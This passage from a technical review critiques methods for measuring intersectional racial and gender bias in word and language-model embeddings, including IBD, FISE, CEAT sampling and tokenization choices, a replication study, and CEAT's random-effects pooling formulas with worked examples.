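The paper also plots a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for each task, showing the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. Unlike accuracy, the curve doesn't depend on how rare the positive words are, only on how the scores rank the words. Random scores give a curve near the diagonal, and a curve well above it means the group's words tend to score higher than the others. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen positive word scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

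A procedure can rank words fairly well and still have poor accuracy at its chosen threshold. The curves could therefore support the claim that GloVe contains some information about the stereotypes people hold of Black women, even though most of the flagged words are wrong. But this evidence is imprecise, because there are only six positive words and each one moves the true positive rate by 17 percentage points.

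The choice of negative words matters too. Insects make up 25 of the 84 negatives in the IBD task for Black women, and they should be easier to reject than stereotypes of other groups. But some insect words might lean towards Black women's names, because in GloVe both insects and African American names lie relatively close to unpleasant words.

The labels include only words that participants mentioned, and a word they left out may still be associated with the group in GloVe. "Dark-skinned" counts as emergent for both Black women and Black men because it is on both lists but not on the list for African Americans in general. If EIBD correctly removed the word because it is tied to race, the evaluation would count that as an error. The labels for Mexican American women are also imprecise. According to W. W. Norton's *Stereotypes, Power, and Subordination*, another chapter from the same textbook,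 the participants described Latinx people, a much broader group.

Guo and Caliskan acknowledge that their test covers a closed set of words and that searching the full vocabulary would require people to check the results. Even a 5% false positive rate would produce about 110,000 false positives across GloVe's 2.2 million tokens.

### The words in the contextual tests

Guo and Caliskan present their four intersectional tests, I1 to I4, as following on from IBD and EIBD, but the words printed for these tests come from the human lists. Test I1 uses 13 of the 14 words for Black women, leaving out "assertive" because it is also on the list for white men. Test I2 uses the nine emergent words, again without "assertive". The two tests for Mexican American women follow the same pattern. None of the procedures' false alarms appear, so their mistakes did not affect these tests, but the scores on I1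 to I4 are not evidence that the procedures work.

The tests of emergent bias, I2 and I4, are also less specific than their names imply. The human lists contain only three emergent words for white men, too few for a test, so both tests compare the women's emergent words with ordinary stereotypes of white men, such as "rich", "successful" and "tall". A high score could come mostly from those stereotypes lying close to white men's names.

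Feeding IBD's output into an association test that uses the same names and vectors would be circular. IBD selects words because they lie close to those names, so the test would give a high score almost automatically. Switching from GloVe to a contextual model weakens this circularity but may not eliminate it, because the two models could share accidental associations with particular names. Using half the names to find the words and the other half to test them would help.

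### Placing words along two axes

Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, introduced an alternative, Flexible Intersectional Stereotype Extraction (FISE). It represents groups with descriptive words such as "rich", "wealthy" and "affluent", so it can cover social class and other categories that first names do not reveal. For each trait or occupation, FISE calculates the mean cosine similarity to the words for one group and subtracts the mean cosine similarity to the words for the opposite group. Doing this for gender and for race gives each trait or occupation two coordinates. A trait that leans towards men on one axis and towards white people on the other goes into the quadrant for white men.

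Charlesworth and colleagues tested FISE on 143 occupations, using American employment and earnings data. It put 57% of occupations in the right quadrant for gender and race, 47% for gender and class, and 51% for race and class. None of these rates differed significantly from chance. For race and class, labeling every occupation "white and rich" would have been right 53% of the time. For occupations with a clear demographic profile, such as under 30% or over 70% women, the rates rose to about 70% and were significantly or marginally better than chance. FISE can therefore recover strong patterns, but its placement of borderline words is unreliable.

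They then applied it to 100 personality traits. The table shows the percentage of traits in each quadrant for three sets of static embeddings and three ways of extracting vectors from BERT.

| Embeddings | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, web text | 59 | 30 | 6 | 5 |
| GloVe, Wikipedia | 46 | 21 | 10 | 23 |
| fastText, Wikipedia | 40 | 24 | 15 | 21 |
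| BERT, first part of each group word, with template | 26 | 61 | 7 | 6 |
| BERT, whole group words, with template | 35 | 56 | 2 | 7 |
| BERT, whole group words, no template | 27 | 45 | 9 | 19 |

White men and white women together receive most of the traits in every row, but the quadrant with the most traits changes from white men in the static embeddings to white women in BERT. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that BERT may highlight less expected combinations of high and low status. The counts also depend on where zero falls on each axis. If the words for women lie slightly closer to all traits, many traits can cross into a women's quadrant even if their order on the axis stays the same.

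To compare the kinds of traits in each quadrant, the researchers standardised the scores on each axis, which largely evens out the number of traits per quadrant. In the GloVe vectors trained on web text, the share of positive traits then ranged only from 43% for Black men to 56% for white men, with Black women at 48%. Class made a much larger difference, with positive traits making up 78% of those for rich white people and 21% of those for poor Black people.

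FISE cannot identify emergent stereotypes because it builds the race and gender axes separately, a limitation Charlesworth and colleagues acknowledge. A trait tied only to a combination of race and gender would sit near the centre of the plot. Their BERT version starts from combined phrases, such as "a rich Black woman", but it calculates each axis by averaging over the other categories. This discards the differences between combinations that make up an interaction.

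Adding up the separate effects of each social category approximates human stereotypes about competence better than those about warmth. In *Intersectional complexity in stereotype content*, Heiserman asked 1,762 people to rate 360 combinations of gender, sexuality, age, race and class. The separate effects of the five categories explained most of the variation in perceived competence, but only about a third of the variation in perceived warmth.

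*WordBias*, an interactive tool by Ghai, Hoque and Mueller (2021), uses much the same logic for static embeddings. It averages the vectors of each group's words, then scores every word in the vocabulary by how much closer it lies to one group's average than to the opposite group's. The tool shows one vertical axis per category and draws each word as a line across the axes. Selecting the "male" end of one axis and the "Islam" end of another lists the words strongly associated with both groups.

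In a case study on word2vec vectors trained on Google News, Ghai and colleagues listed words that ranked in the top quarter for every selected group. The list for Black Muslim men included many words about crime and violence, and the list for poor women included words about eviction, homelessness and discrimination. The list for young Christian men included words such as "brilliant" and "career". Their tool can convert scores into percentile ranks to make the axes comparable, but they warn that a word can rank highly with a negligible raw score if most other scores are close to zero.

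*WordBias* calls a word intersectional when it is strongly associated with each constituent group, so its list describes only how separate stereotypes overlap. EIBD removes any word strongly associated with even one of those groups. Two researchers could therefore search the same vectors for "intersectional bias" and get lists with no words in common.

### Choosing the traits in advance

Another option is to use a fixed set of traits from social psychology for every group. *Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models* (Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2022) used 16 pairs of opposite traits, such as powerless and powerful, traditional and modern, or cold and warm. The pairs come from a model of stereotypes that Koch and colleagues developed from people's judgements of many groups. Comparisons between groups then do not depend on words tailored to one of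 them, but the traits are too general to capture specific stereotypes such as that of the angry Black woman.

Cao and colleagues measured these traits in BERT and RoBERTa, a related model from 2019. Their sensitivity test takes a sentence such as "The woman is …" and calculates how much the model's last layer would have to change for a given trait to become the top prediction. A smaller change means a stronger association. The score also adjusts for how easily the trait becomes the top prediction when the group is hidden.

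For comparison, people rated how American society views 25 groups on each pair of traits, with 20 ratings per group kept after quality checks. In RoBERTa, the rank correlation with these ratings was 0.199 for the sensitivity test and 0.019 for a version of CEAT adapted to single groups. In BERT, the two correlations were almost equal, at 0.116 and 0.111. Using theory-based traits does not by itself guarantee that an embedding score will match human stereotypes.

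For intersectional groups, Cao and colleagues call a trait emergent if its score for the combined group exceeds its score for both components:

emergent score = S(group, trait) − max[S(component 1, trait), S(component 2, trait)]

They also look for scores well below those of both components. Like the criterion that Rahul and colleagues tested, this rule can flag cases where two effects simply add together. Some of the top results were odd. RoBERTa associated mechanics of almost every nationality with being trustworthy and likeable, apparently because the score for "mechanic" alone was unusually low.

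Judged against Ghavami and Peplau's lists for race and gender, 83% of the emergent traits that the method detected were correct, and it found 65% of those it should have found. Random guessing would give 72% and 50%, so the improvement is modest, and Cao and colleagues conclude that the model is not particularly good at identifying emergent stereotypes. The trait scores also vary with word order. Scores for pairs such as "Asian teenager" and "teenage Asian person" had an average correlation of only 0.69, compared with 0.56 for a combined group and its more similar component. Part of the apparent difference between a combined group and its components may therefore come from phrasing.

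Researchers still use theory-based wording with current models. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied WEAT to job postings, using embedding models from the Gemma and Qwen3 families. Some postings had agentic wording, which stresses traits such as assertiveness, and others had communal wording, which stresses warmth and cooperation. The agentic postings leaned further towards male terms than the communal ones, with effect sizes (d) between 1.01 and 1.45. The paper infers that communal postings must lie closer to female than to male terms, but this does not follow from d. It could be just as high if both kinds of posting leaned towards male terms and the agentic ones leaned further.

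## Choosing the sentences and extracting the vectors

After choosing the groups and attribute words, a researcher must find sentences containing each word and decide how to get a vector from each sentence. Published studies differ on nearly all of these choices, some of which can reverse the sign of a score.

### How CEAT collects its vectors

Guo and Caliskan took their sentences from 500 million comments posted in 2014 on Reddit, a discussion website. Each CEAT has four steps:

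1. Retrieve comments that contain each target or attribute word.
2. Run them through the model and keep that word's vector. For BERT, GPT and GPT-2 the vector comes from the top layer, the last stage of the computation. For ELMo it is the sum over all layers.
3. If the model splits the word into pieces, keep only the vector of the last piece.
4. Pick one vector at random for every word and compute the effect size d. Repeat this 10,000 times.

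Vectors from upper layers usually depend more on the sentence than those from lower layers, so step 2 tends to increase the differences between draws. Husse and Spitz report that Guo and Caliskan kept only four words on either side of the word of interest, so the model processes at most nine words, and a pronoun further away has no effect on the vector.

Every draw for a word uses a new comment unless the word occurs in fewer than 10,000 comments, in which case the draws reuse comments. If Tanisha occurred in only 50 comments, each would be drawn about 200 times, and the 10,000 draws would contain just 50 contexts for that name. Adding contexts would require more comments rather than more draws, and Husse and Spitz suggest sampling from a larger corpus than one year of Reddit.

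### Templates or natural sentences

Templates such as "This is Katie" put every name in the same sentence, so any difference between two names' vectors comes from the names. Natural sentences differ from name to name. If Reddit users mentioned Andrew mostly in stories about work and Latisha mostly in jokes, the score would reflect those contexts as well as the model's associations with the names.

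The case for natural sentences is that templates cover very little of how people use a name. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) cites work by Delobelle and colleagues in which the choice of template changed the results significantly, and results from different templates correlated little. A handful of templates is therefore itself a narrow sample of contexts.

Any corpus has its own slant. Husse and Spitz note that Reddit's users are mostly young, male and American, and suggest trying news reports or parliamentary proceedings as well. Reddit comments also differ from the books and Wikipedia articles used to train BERT. CEAT does not require Reddit, and Orgad and Belinkov list more than a dozen other datasets that could supply its sentences.

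Husse and Spitz ran CEAT with both template sentences and Reddit sentences. Each cell below gives the template score first and the Reddit score second. OPT is a model that Meta released in 2022. Test I1 compares how strongly the names of white men and Black women are associated with stereotypes of the two groups.

| Model | Men's / women's names, career / family | White / Black people's names, pleasant / unpleasant | I1 |
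|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 0.68 / 1.43 | 0.32 / 0.46 | 0.62 / 1.03 |
| BERT | 0.30 / 0.35 | 0.55 / 0.20 | 1.43 / 0.54 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 / 0.03 | 0.55 / 0.25 | −0.53 / 0.48 |
| OPT | 0.84 / 0.26 | −0.21 / 0.21 | 1.01 / 0.71 |

On I1, GPT-2 shows the stereotype with Reddit comments and its opposite with templates. In the three newer models, most scores are smaller with Reddit comments. One likely reason is that giving each name a different sentence adds scatter within each group, which lowers d even if the gap between the groups stays the same. In ELMo, however, most scores are larger with Reddit comments, and Husse and Spitz call their results on the choice between the two sentence types inconclusive.

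Templates worked slightly better than natural sentences on a simpler problem, finding the direction that separates masculine from feminine nouns in Spanish and French. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, estimated this direction once from templates and once from Wikipedia sentences, using about 6,000 nouns per language. Removing the template direction closed 96% to 99% of the gap between the two kinds of noun, compared with 95% to 98% for the Wikipedia direction. Templates were slightly ahead in all six combinations of language and model.

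Xiao and Li also measured how much of the difference between pairs such as "actor" and "actriz" remained after the removal. On a score that combines both measures, templates did better in three combinations and Wikipedia in the other three, although they conclude that templates are best overall. Grammatical gender should suit templates particularly well, because a noun keeps its gender in every sentence. A social stereotype may show up in only some contexts, so a few neutral templates could miss it.

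Natural sentences could also supply information that a name lacks, such as gender from a nearby "she". Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, tested whether such cues affect a word's vector, using job titles in a Dutch BERT model that they trained on 508 books. They found a direction that separates words such as "father" from words such as "mother" with about 92% accuracy. They then built 5,148 sentences such as "She is a plumber" and checked whether the job title's vector fell on the side that matched the subject's gender.

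It did so in 82.5% of sentences that matched the stereotype for the job, but in only 43.7% of those that went against it. For women in typically male jobs, the figure was 9% with the ordinary job title and 83% when the title had a feminine ending. The model's vectors reflected the form of the job title far more than the "she" at the start of the sentence.

This measure counts only which side of the line a vector falls on, so the vector for "plumber" could move a long way towards the female side after "she" and still count as an error. Comparing the same title after "he" and after "she" would show how far the pronoun moves its vector. The model is also small, and ordinary Dutch job titles were historically male forms. Klein and colleagues' result is a reason to check whether pronouns affect the vectors of English names, but it doesn't settle the question.

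A compromise is to put all the names in turn into the same natural sentences. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) does this with questions about everyday social situations, in which the right answer shouldn't depend on the name. An and Rudinger point out that the method fails where the name matters, as in a sentence about the year Adam Smith or Bessie Smith was born.

### Fresh sentences or the same ones

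A researcher comparing several models can draw new sentences for each or use one set for all. Sharing one set makes the comparison fairer, because differences between the models then can't come from differences in the sentences. Guo and Caliskan did both, and the effect sizes for the same model changed with the sentences. BERT's mean effect size on career and family was 0.92 with random sentences and 0.41 with the shared set. On science and arts, it was −0.07 with random sentences and 0.17 with the shared set.

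The next table, calculated from their main results, summarises the change between the two versions over 14 tests.

| Model | Average change in the mean | Largest change | Tests that changed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0 |
| BERT | 0.22 | 0.51 | 2 |
| GPT | 0.09 | 0.32 | 2 |
| GPT-2 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 4 |

Guo and Caliskan write that the choice between random and fixed sentences leads to "low variance" in the scores. That is fair for ELMo, but not for BERT, whose score for career and family fell by more than half. Several of the scores that changed sign were close to zero, but GPT-2's score for white and Black people's names went from −0.19 to 0.09, and its score for mental and physical illness went from 0.10 to −0.21.

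Random variation between draws can't explain the largest changes. Since d lies between −2 and 2, its standard deviation across draws is at most 2, and the mean of 10,000 independent draws has a standard error of at most 2/√10,000, or 0.02. Two such means would rarely differ by more than 0.06. Draws that reuse comments aren't fully independent, but a separate run with 1,000 random draws gave 0.91 for BERT on career and family, almost the same as 0.92. So either the shared sentences differed systematically from the random ones, or the two versions differed in some other way. Guo and Caliskan don't explain which.

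For this reason, a small standard error around a CEAT mean is weak evidence that another researcher would get the same number. A better check is to collect several separate sets of sentences, run every model on each set, and report how much the means differ between sets.

### What the replication found

Husse and Spitz provide such an outside check by rerunning four methods on eight tests. The first three were SEAT with sentence vectors, as May and colleagues designed it; SEAT with word vectors, as Tan and Celis adapted it; and CEAT. The fourth, by Kurita and colleagues, hides the group word in a sentence and measures how much an attribute word changes the probability that BERT assigns to the hidden word, so it uses no vectors. Husse and Spitz also added OPT and BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022, to ELMo, BERT and GPT-2.

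Their largest correction is to the early ELMo scores. May and colleagues' code gave ELMo each sentence as one string instead of a list of words, so the scores came from vectors for characters. After the fix, ELMo's word-vector score rose from −0.10 to 1.41 on career and family, and from 0.01 to 1.24 on flowers and insects.

The fourth method was sensitive to the choice of words and sentences. Kurita and colleagues had shortened the word lists, for example by replacing men's and women's names with six words such as "he" and "girls". On the career and family test, Husse and Spitz got 0.54 with the short lists and 1.00 with the full lists of names, while Kurita and colleagues had reported 1.12. On Reddit comments, the probabilities of rare words were so small that the method returned a score for only three of the eight tests.

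The table shows their results for CEAT, with Guo and Caliskan's same-sentence scores in brackets where they exist. Test I2 is like I1 but uses only the emergent stereotypes of Black women.

| Test | ELMo | BERT | GPT-2 | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects, pleasant / unpleasant | 1.32 (1.35) | 0.72 (0.64) | 0.10 (0.21) | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| White / Black people's names, pleasant / unpleasant | 0.46 (0.47) | 0.20 (0.31) | 0.25 (0.09) | 0.21 | −0.04 |
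| Men's / women's names, career / family | 1.43 (1.31) | 0.35 (0.41) | 0.03 (0.34) | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Men's / women's names, occupations | 1.22 | 0.40 | −0.02 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Mental / physical illness, temporary / permanent | 1.04 (1.01) | 0.02 (0.40) | −0.06 (−0.21) | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Recommended / other phrases for disability, good / bad traits | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| I1 | 1.03 (1.25) | 0.54 (0.98) | 0.48 (−0.19) | 0.71 | 0.21 |
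| I2 | 1.11 (1.27) | 0.51 (1.00) | 0.30 (−0.14) | 0.81 | 0.16 |

Husse and Spitz describe the differences as marginal, apart from the reversed signs for GPT-2 on I1 and I2. This is true for ELMo, but BERT's scores on the two intersectional tests fell by almost half, and its score on illness and GPT-2's score on career and family both fell nearly to zero.

Different methods don't always agree either. Across the eight tests, the correlation between CEAT and SEAT with word vectors was 0.79 for ELMo and 0.62 for BERT, but only 0.08 for GPT-2.

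Husse and Spitz attribute GPT-2's reversed signs to one attribute word. They used "fried-chicken" and say Guo and Caliskan shortened it to "chicken". But the word lists in Guo and Caliskan's appendix include "fried-chicken", and it is only one of 13 words in I1 and one of eight in I2. Husse and Spitz's own results also suggest another explanation.

### Which piece stands for a split word

Most language models have a fixed vocabulary of whole words and word pieces. The tokenizer, which splits text into these units, keeps a common name whole but splits a rare one into pieces, each with its own vector. A researcher can then represent the name with the first piece's vector, the last piece's, or the average of all the pieces. ELMo doesn't require this choice because it gives every word a single vector.

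Guo and Caliskan used the last piece's vector because GPT and GPT-2 process text from left to right, so only that vector can contain information about the entire word. For consistency, they also used the last piece for BERT. Husse and Spitz averaged the pieces in their main results, then tried all three options.

| Test and model | Guo and Caliskan, last piece (random / same sentences) | Replication, last piece | Replication, average | Replication, first piece |
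|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career / family, BERT | 0.92 / 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Illness, BERT | 0.53 / 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| I1, BERT | 0.77 / 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| I2, BERT | 0.67 / 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| I1, GPT-2 | 0.02 / −0.19 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 1.17 |
| I2, GPT-2 | 0.02 / −0.14 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.83 |

Using each word's last piece, as in the original, the replication gives zero for GPT-2 on both intersectional tests, close to Guo and Caliskan's random-sentence scores of 0.02. BERT's scores on I1 and I2 also return to the original range. The word "chicken" may have had some effect, but most of the disagreement comes from averaging the pieces. The exception is GPT-2's score on career and family, which is still 0.03 with the last piece, compared with 0.34 or more in the original.

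The choice of piece matters most in the tests of bias against Black women, where it changes GPT-2's score on I1 from 0.00 to 1.17. Husse and Spitz conclude that the choice doesn't seem to affect the detected biases. They are right about the career and family test, because all its names, such as John and Amy, are whole words in BERT's vocabulary. When they restricted the lists for I1 and I2 to words in that vocabulary, nothing usable was left.

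The score of 1.17 is also the hardest to interpret, because in GPT-2 the vector of a word's first piece depends only on that piece and the text before it. If the tokenizer splits "Latisha" after "Lat", the first piece would have the same vector as the "Lat" in "Latitude", if that word were split at the same place and followed the same text. A high score with first pieces therefore describes fragments of the names and attribute words rather than the whole words. Using the last piece causes a milder problem in BERT, because names that share an ending may get similar vectors for that reason alone.

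Husse and Spitz's advice to use word vectors is easier to support. Replacing them with sentence vectors lowers BERT's CEAT score on I1 from 0.54 to 0.06 and ELMo's score on career and family from 1.43 to 0.51. More broadly, they recommend reporting every such choice, since many appear only in appendices or code.

### First names as stand-ins for groups

Whether a tokenizer splits a name depends partly on the race and gender associated with it. According to An and Rudinger, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) found that white men's names appear most often in training text and are the least likely to be split. An and Rudinger confirmed the pattern for BERT's tokenizer with 5,748 names from American voter files.

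They then tested whether splitting a name into pieces affects the model independently of race and gender. They put each of 686 names into questions and recorded how often a BERT model chose wrong answers containing particular words, such as "violent". These error patterns distinguished whole names from split names almost perfectly within the same race and gender. They also distinguished most racial and gender groups when the names had the same number of pieces. Splitting and demographics therefore both affect the model, though the results for GPT-2 and RoBERTa were weaker.

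The imbalance persists in current models. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter register against 12 tokenizers. Among the more common names, 64.8% of white men's stayed whole in at least one tokenizer, compared with 12.1% of Black women's. Black people's names had 0.42 times the odds of staying whole that white people's had, even after adjusting for frequency and length, so rarity is only part of the reason.

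I1 and I2 compare these two groups. A high score on either test could come partly from comparing whole names with split ones. Nayeem and Rafiei matched 200 pairs of whole and split names within the same race and gender, with similar frequency and length. The whole and split names still differed in how readily the models' internal layers favoured words such as "excellent" in contexts like hiring. They caution that splitting may not be the cause, since nobody knows how often each name occurred in training.

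Matching names across groups by frequency and number of pieces would make I1 and I2 more reliable. But if only one in eight of Black women's names stays whole, a list of whole names may not represent the group.

Husse and Spitz note that names also carry information about age and religion. Aisha and Malika, both on the list for Black women, are common Muslim names. One of Guo and Caliskan's tests uses first names to represent young and old people. Its scores are small, at most 0.24 in any model, so age differences between the lists probably explain little of the larger race gaps on pleasantness.

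Class is harder to dismiss, because parents' income and education influence the names they choose, and the attribute words for white men in I1 include "rich", "privileged" and "high-status". If the Black women's names on the list suggest a poorer background than the white men's, the score will reflect class as well as race and gender. Comparing names from similar class backgrounds would help separate class from the other two.

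The alternative is to name the groups directly. Husse and Spitz recommend this for gender, where "man" and "woman" are ordinary words and carry less information about ethnicity than a first name. The choice still affects the result. ELMo's score on career and family is 1.43 with names and 0.32 with group words. For Black women, they had to use phrases such as "Kenyan American female", and GPT-2's score on I1 went from 0.48 with names to −0.54 with these phrases. Such phrases are rare, and many specify a national origin that the stereotypes don't mention. Husse and Spitz therefore prefer names for race and intersectional groups.

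## Computing and pooling the distribution of effect sizes

Once every word has a set of vectors from different sentences, CEAT draws from them repeatedly to compute thousands of effect sizes. It treats each draw as a small study and combines the effect sizes with formulas from meta-analysis, the branch of statistics that pools the results of separate studies.

### The algorithm

CEAT does the following for each draw:

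1. Pick one stored vector at random for every word and compute the effect size d.
2. Compute V, the within-draw variance, which is meant to express how uncertain this d is.
3. Run the WEAT permutation test to get a p-value for this draw alone.
4. Store the results and start again with a new draw.

After N draws, CEAT pools the N effect sizes into the combined effect size (CES) and calculates one overall p-value. Guo and Caliskan set N to 10,000. A histogram of the stored values of d shows how much the score depends on the sentences. The pooling does not use the permutation p-values.

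The career and family test has sixteen names and sixteen attribute words, so each draw needs 256 cosines and the whole test needs about 2.6 million.

### One true effect or many

Meta-analysis has two main ways to combine results. A fixed-effect model assumes that all the studies estimate a single true effect and that their results differ only because of error, so it gives precise studies much more weight than imprecise ones. A random-effects model assumes that the true effect varies from study to study, and it estimates the average of those effects. It weights studies more equally because even a perfectly precise study measures only one of these effects.

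*A basic introduction to fixed-effect and random-effects models for meta-analysis* (2010) notes that the two models use similar formulas and sometimes give similar estimates, but rest on fundamentally different assumptions. The choice of model can greatly change the width of the confidence interval. Schmidt, Oh and Hayes (2009) reanalysed 68 meta-analyses from *Psychological Bulletin* with two random-effects procedures. They found that the published fixed-effect confidence intervals were on average 52% too narrow for conclusions meant to generalise beyond the studies at hand.

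Guo and Caliskan chose random effects because they expect the effect size to change with the context. This is the natural choice for CEAT, since any difference between the associations of "Amy" in "The board promoted Amy" and "The baby woke Amy" is part of what the test is meant to measure. For the method, they cite Borenstein, Hedges and Rothstein (2007), in *Meta-Analysis*, among others. They take their procedure from Hedges and Vevea, whose version is one of the two that Schmidt and colleagues applied.

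### The formulas

Write dᵢ for the effect size of draw i and Vᵢ for its within-draw variance. The calculation starts with fixed-effect weights:

Wᵢ = 1 / Vᵢ

The next quantity, Q, measures how far the effect sizes scatter around their weighted mean:

Q = Σ Wᵢdᵢ² − (Σ Wᵢdᵢ)² / Σ Wᵢ

If the draws differed only through within-draw error, Q would be about N − 1. Anything above that counts as real variation between draws. A scaling factor, c, converts the excess into the units of a variance:

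c = Σ Wᵢ − Σ Wᵢ² / Σ Wᵢ

between-draw variance = (Q − (N − 1)) / c, or 0 if Q is less than N − 1

The final weights include both kinds of variance, and the CES is the weighted mean:

vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + between-draw variance)

CES = Σ vᵢdᵢ / Σ vᵢ

The standard error and two-sided p-value follow from the same weights:

SE = √(1 / Σ vᵢ)

p = 2 × [1 − Φ(|CES / SE|)]

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ(1.96) is 0.975 and a CES 1.96 standard errors from zero has a p-value of 0.05. Unlike WEAT's one-sided permutation test, this test is two-sided, because some scores are negative.

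### Three draws by hand

Suppose three draws give effect sizes of 1.2, 0.1 and −0.7, each with a within-draw variance of 0.01. Every Wᵢ is then 100.

- Σ Wᵢdᵢ² = 100 × (1.44 + 0.01 + 0.49) = 194
- Σ Wᵢdᵢ = 100 × 0.6 = 60
- Q = 194 − 60²/300 = 182
- c = 300 − 30,000/300 = 200
- between-draw variance = (182 − 2)/200 = 0.9

Each final weight is 1/(0.01 + 0.9), or about 1.1. Because the weights are equal, the CES is the plain average of the three scores, 0.2. The standard error is √(0.91/3), or about 0.55, and the p-value is 0.72, so three scores this far apart provide almost no evidence about whether the average differs from zero.

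A fixed-effect model would also give 0.2, but with a standard error of √(1/300), or 0.058. The p-value would be about 0.0005, so three contradictory scores would look like strong evidence of a small bias.

In the example, the ordinary sample variance of 1.2, 0.1 and −0.7 is 0.91, the sum of the two variances above. Whenever all the draws have the same V and Q is at least N − 1, the between-draw variance is the sample variance minus V. V then cancels out of both the CES and its standard error, so the CES is the plain mean of the scores and the standard error is their standard deviation divided by √N.

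### The within-draw variance is not a sampling variance

In a meta-analysis, V is the sampling variance of a study's result, which is how much the result would vary if the researchers repeated the study with new participants. Guo and Caliskan's appendix instead defines V as the variance of the associations s(w, A, B) over all the target words, which is the square of the denominator of d. This measures how much the target words' associations differ from one another rather than how uncertain d is.

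The usual approximation for the sampling variance of Cohen's d, with n₁ and n₂ words in the two groups, is

(n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂) + d²/(2(n₁ + n₂))

The CBU statistics Wiki's *Formula for the standard error of a Cohen's d* adds a small-sample correction to the usual formula for the variance of d. For two groups of eight names and a d of 1, the usual formula gives a variance of 0.28 and the corrected one gives 0.33.

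The two definitions of V can give very different values. For the four invented names in the WEAT example (John, Paul, Amy and Lisa), the associations have a standard deviation of 0.112 and d is 1.79. The appendix's formula gives a V of 0.0125, while the usual approximation gives 1.40, which is more than a hundred times as large.

Shrinking every association a hundredfold leaves d unchanged but makes the appendix's V 10,000 times smaller, so a model whose cosines happen to lie close together would appear to give extremely precise effect sizes. Adding more names of the same kind makes d more certain but leaves the appendix's V roughly the same.

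This definition also gives larger effects more weight. Suppose the groups' mean associations differ by 0.06 in each of two draws. In the first, the standard deviation over all the names is 0.04, so d is 1.5 and V is 0.0016. In the second, the standard deviation is 0.08, so d is 0.75 and V is 0.0064. The first draw gets four times the fixed-effect weight of the second, so the weighted average is 1.35, compared with an unweighted average of 1.125.

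Random-effects weights remove nearly all of this distortion. The between-draw variance for these two draws is 0.277, much larger than either value of V, and the CES is 1.128. The table shows how the weights of two other draws change as the between-draw variance grows.

| Between-draw variance | Weight if V = 0.0025 | Weight if V = 0.01 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 100 | 4.0 |
| 0.01 | 80 | 50 | 1.6 |
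| 0.25 | 3.96 | 3.85 | 1.03 |

The published results suggest that CEAT often operates near the bottom row. For GPT-2 on test I1, which compares white men's and Black women's names, Guo and Caliskan report a CES of 0.05 and a p-value of 0.06 from 1,000 draws. The formulas then imply that the within-draw and between-draw variances add up to somewhere between 0.5 and 1. Even if the names' associations had a standard deviation of 0.1, V would be only 0.01. The CES in such a test is therefore almost a plain average, and the odd definition of V hardly affects it. The weights could matter more in a model whose scores barely change from draw to draw.

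### Why the textbook variance would not repair it

The obvious correction seems to be to replace the appendix's V with the usual approximation. The next table shows the results for the three draws above, assuming eight names in each group.

| | Fixed effect, V = 0.01 | Random effects, V = 0.01 | Random effects, usual approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 182 | 182 | 6.5 |
| Between-draw variance | none assumed | 0.90 | 0.60 |
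| CES | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Standard error | 0.058 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| p-value | 0.0005 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The CES and its p-value barely change, but the between-draw variance falls by a third. The choice of V therefore matters most for measuring how much the bias depends on context.

When the draws agree more closely, the usual approximation misses the variation between them altogether. Suppose three draws give scores of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. The approximation puts V at about 0.28, three times the sample variance of the scores, so Q is below N − 1 and the estimated between-draw variance is zero. CEAT would show no effect of context, even though the score nearly doubles from the lowest draw to the highest. If V were 0.01, the estimated between-draw variance would be 0.08.

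The textbook formula describes the error from choosing one set of names rather than another. Every CEAT draw uses the same names, so all the draws share that error, and it adds nothing to the differences between them. Subtracting it from those differences therefore removes variation that comes from the sentences.

The formula also ignores the fact that CEAT's d cannot exceed 2 and so has less room to vary when it is large. For two groups of eight names and a d of 1.5, the formula gives a variance of 0.32, but allowing for the limit reduces this to about 0.03.

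A simpler approach is to set V to zero, because d is an exact calculation once CEAT has picked the vectors. The CES is then the mean of the d values across draws, and the between-draw variance is their sample variance. Both are easier to explain than the random-effects formulas, and neither needs an estimate of error taken from studies of people.

Later papers keep the original formula. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) repeats the weights when it uses the CES to compare models on career and family. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) uses Guo and Caliskan's code with its default of 10,000 draws, and also calls the spread of the associations "in-sample variance". Husse and Spitz restate the formula in their replication without discussing how to calculate V.

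### The draws are not independent studies

Guo and Caliskan's draws all use the same names, attribute words and collection of Reddit comments, though they describe the draws as "N independent WEATs". The studies in a meta-analysis, by contrast, usually have different participants, and often different research teams.

This is not a problem if the CES is meant to describe only that collection. Each draw is a new random selection from it, and the standard error correctly indicates how far the CES might be from the average over all possible selections.

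Treating the CES as a property of the model is a problem because any peculiarity of the comments or names affects all 10,000 draws. More draws from the same comments and names can't average it out.

Survey statisticians handle this kind of overlap with a design effect, which converts a number of related observations into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

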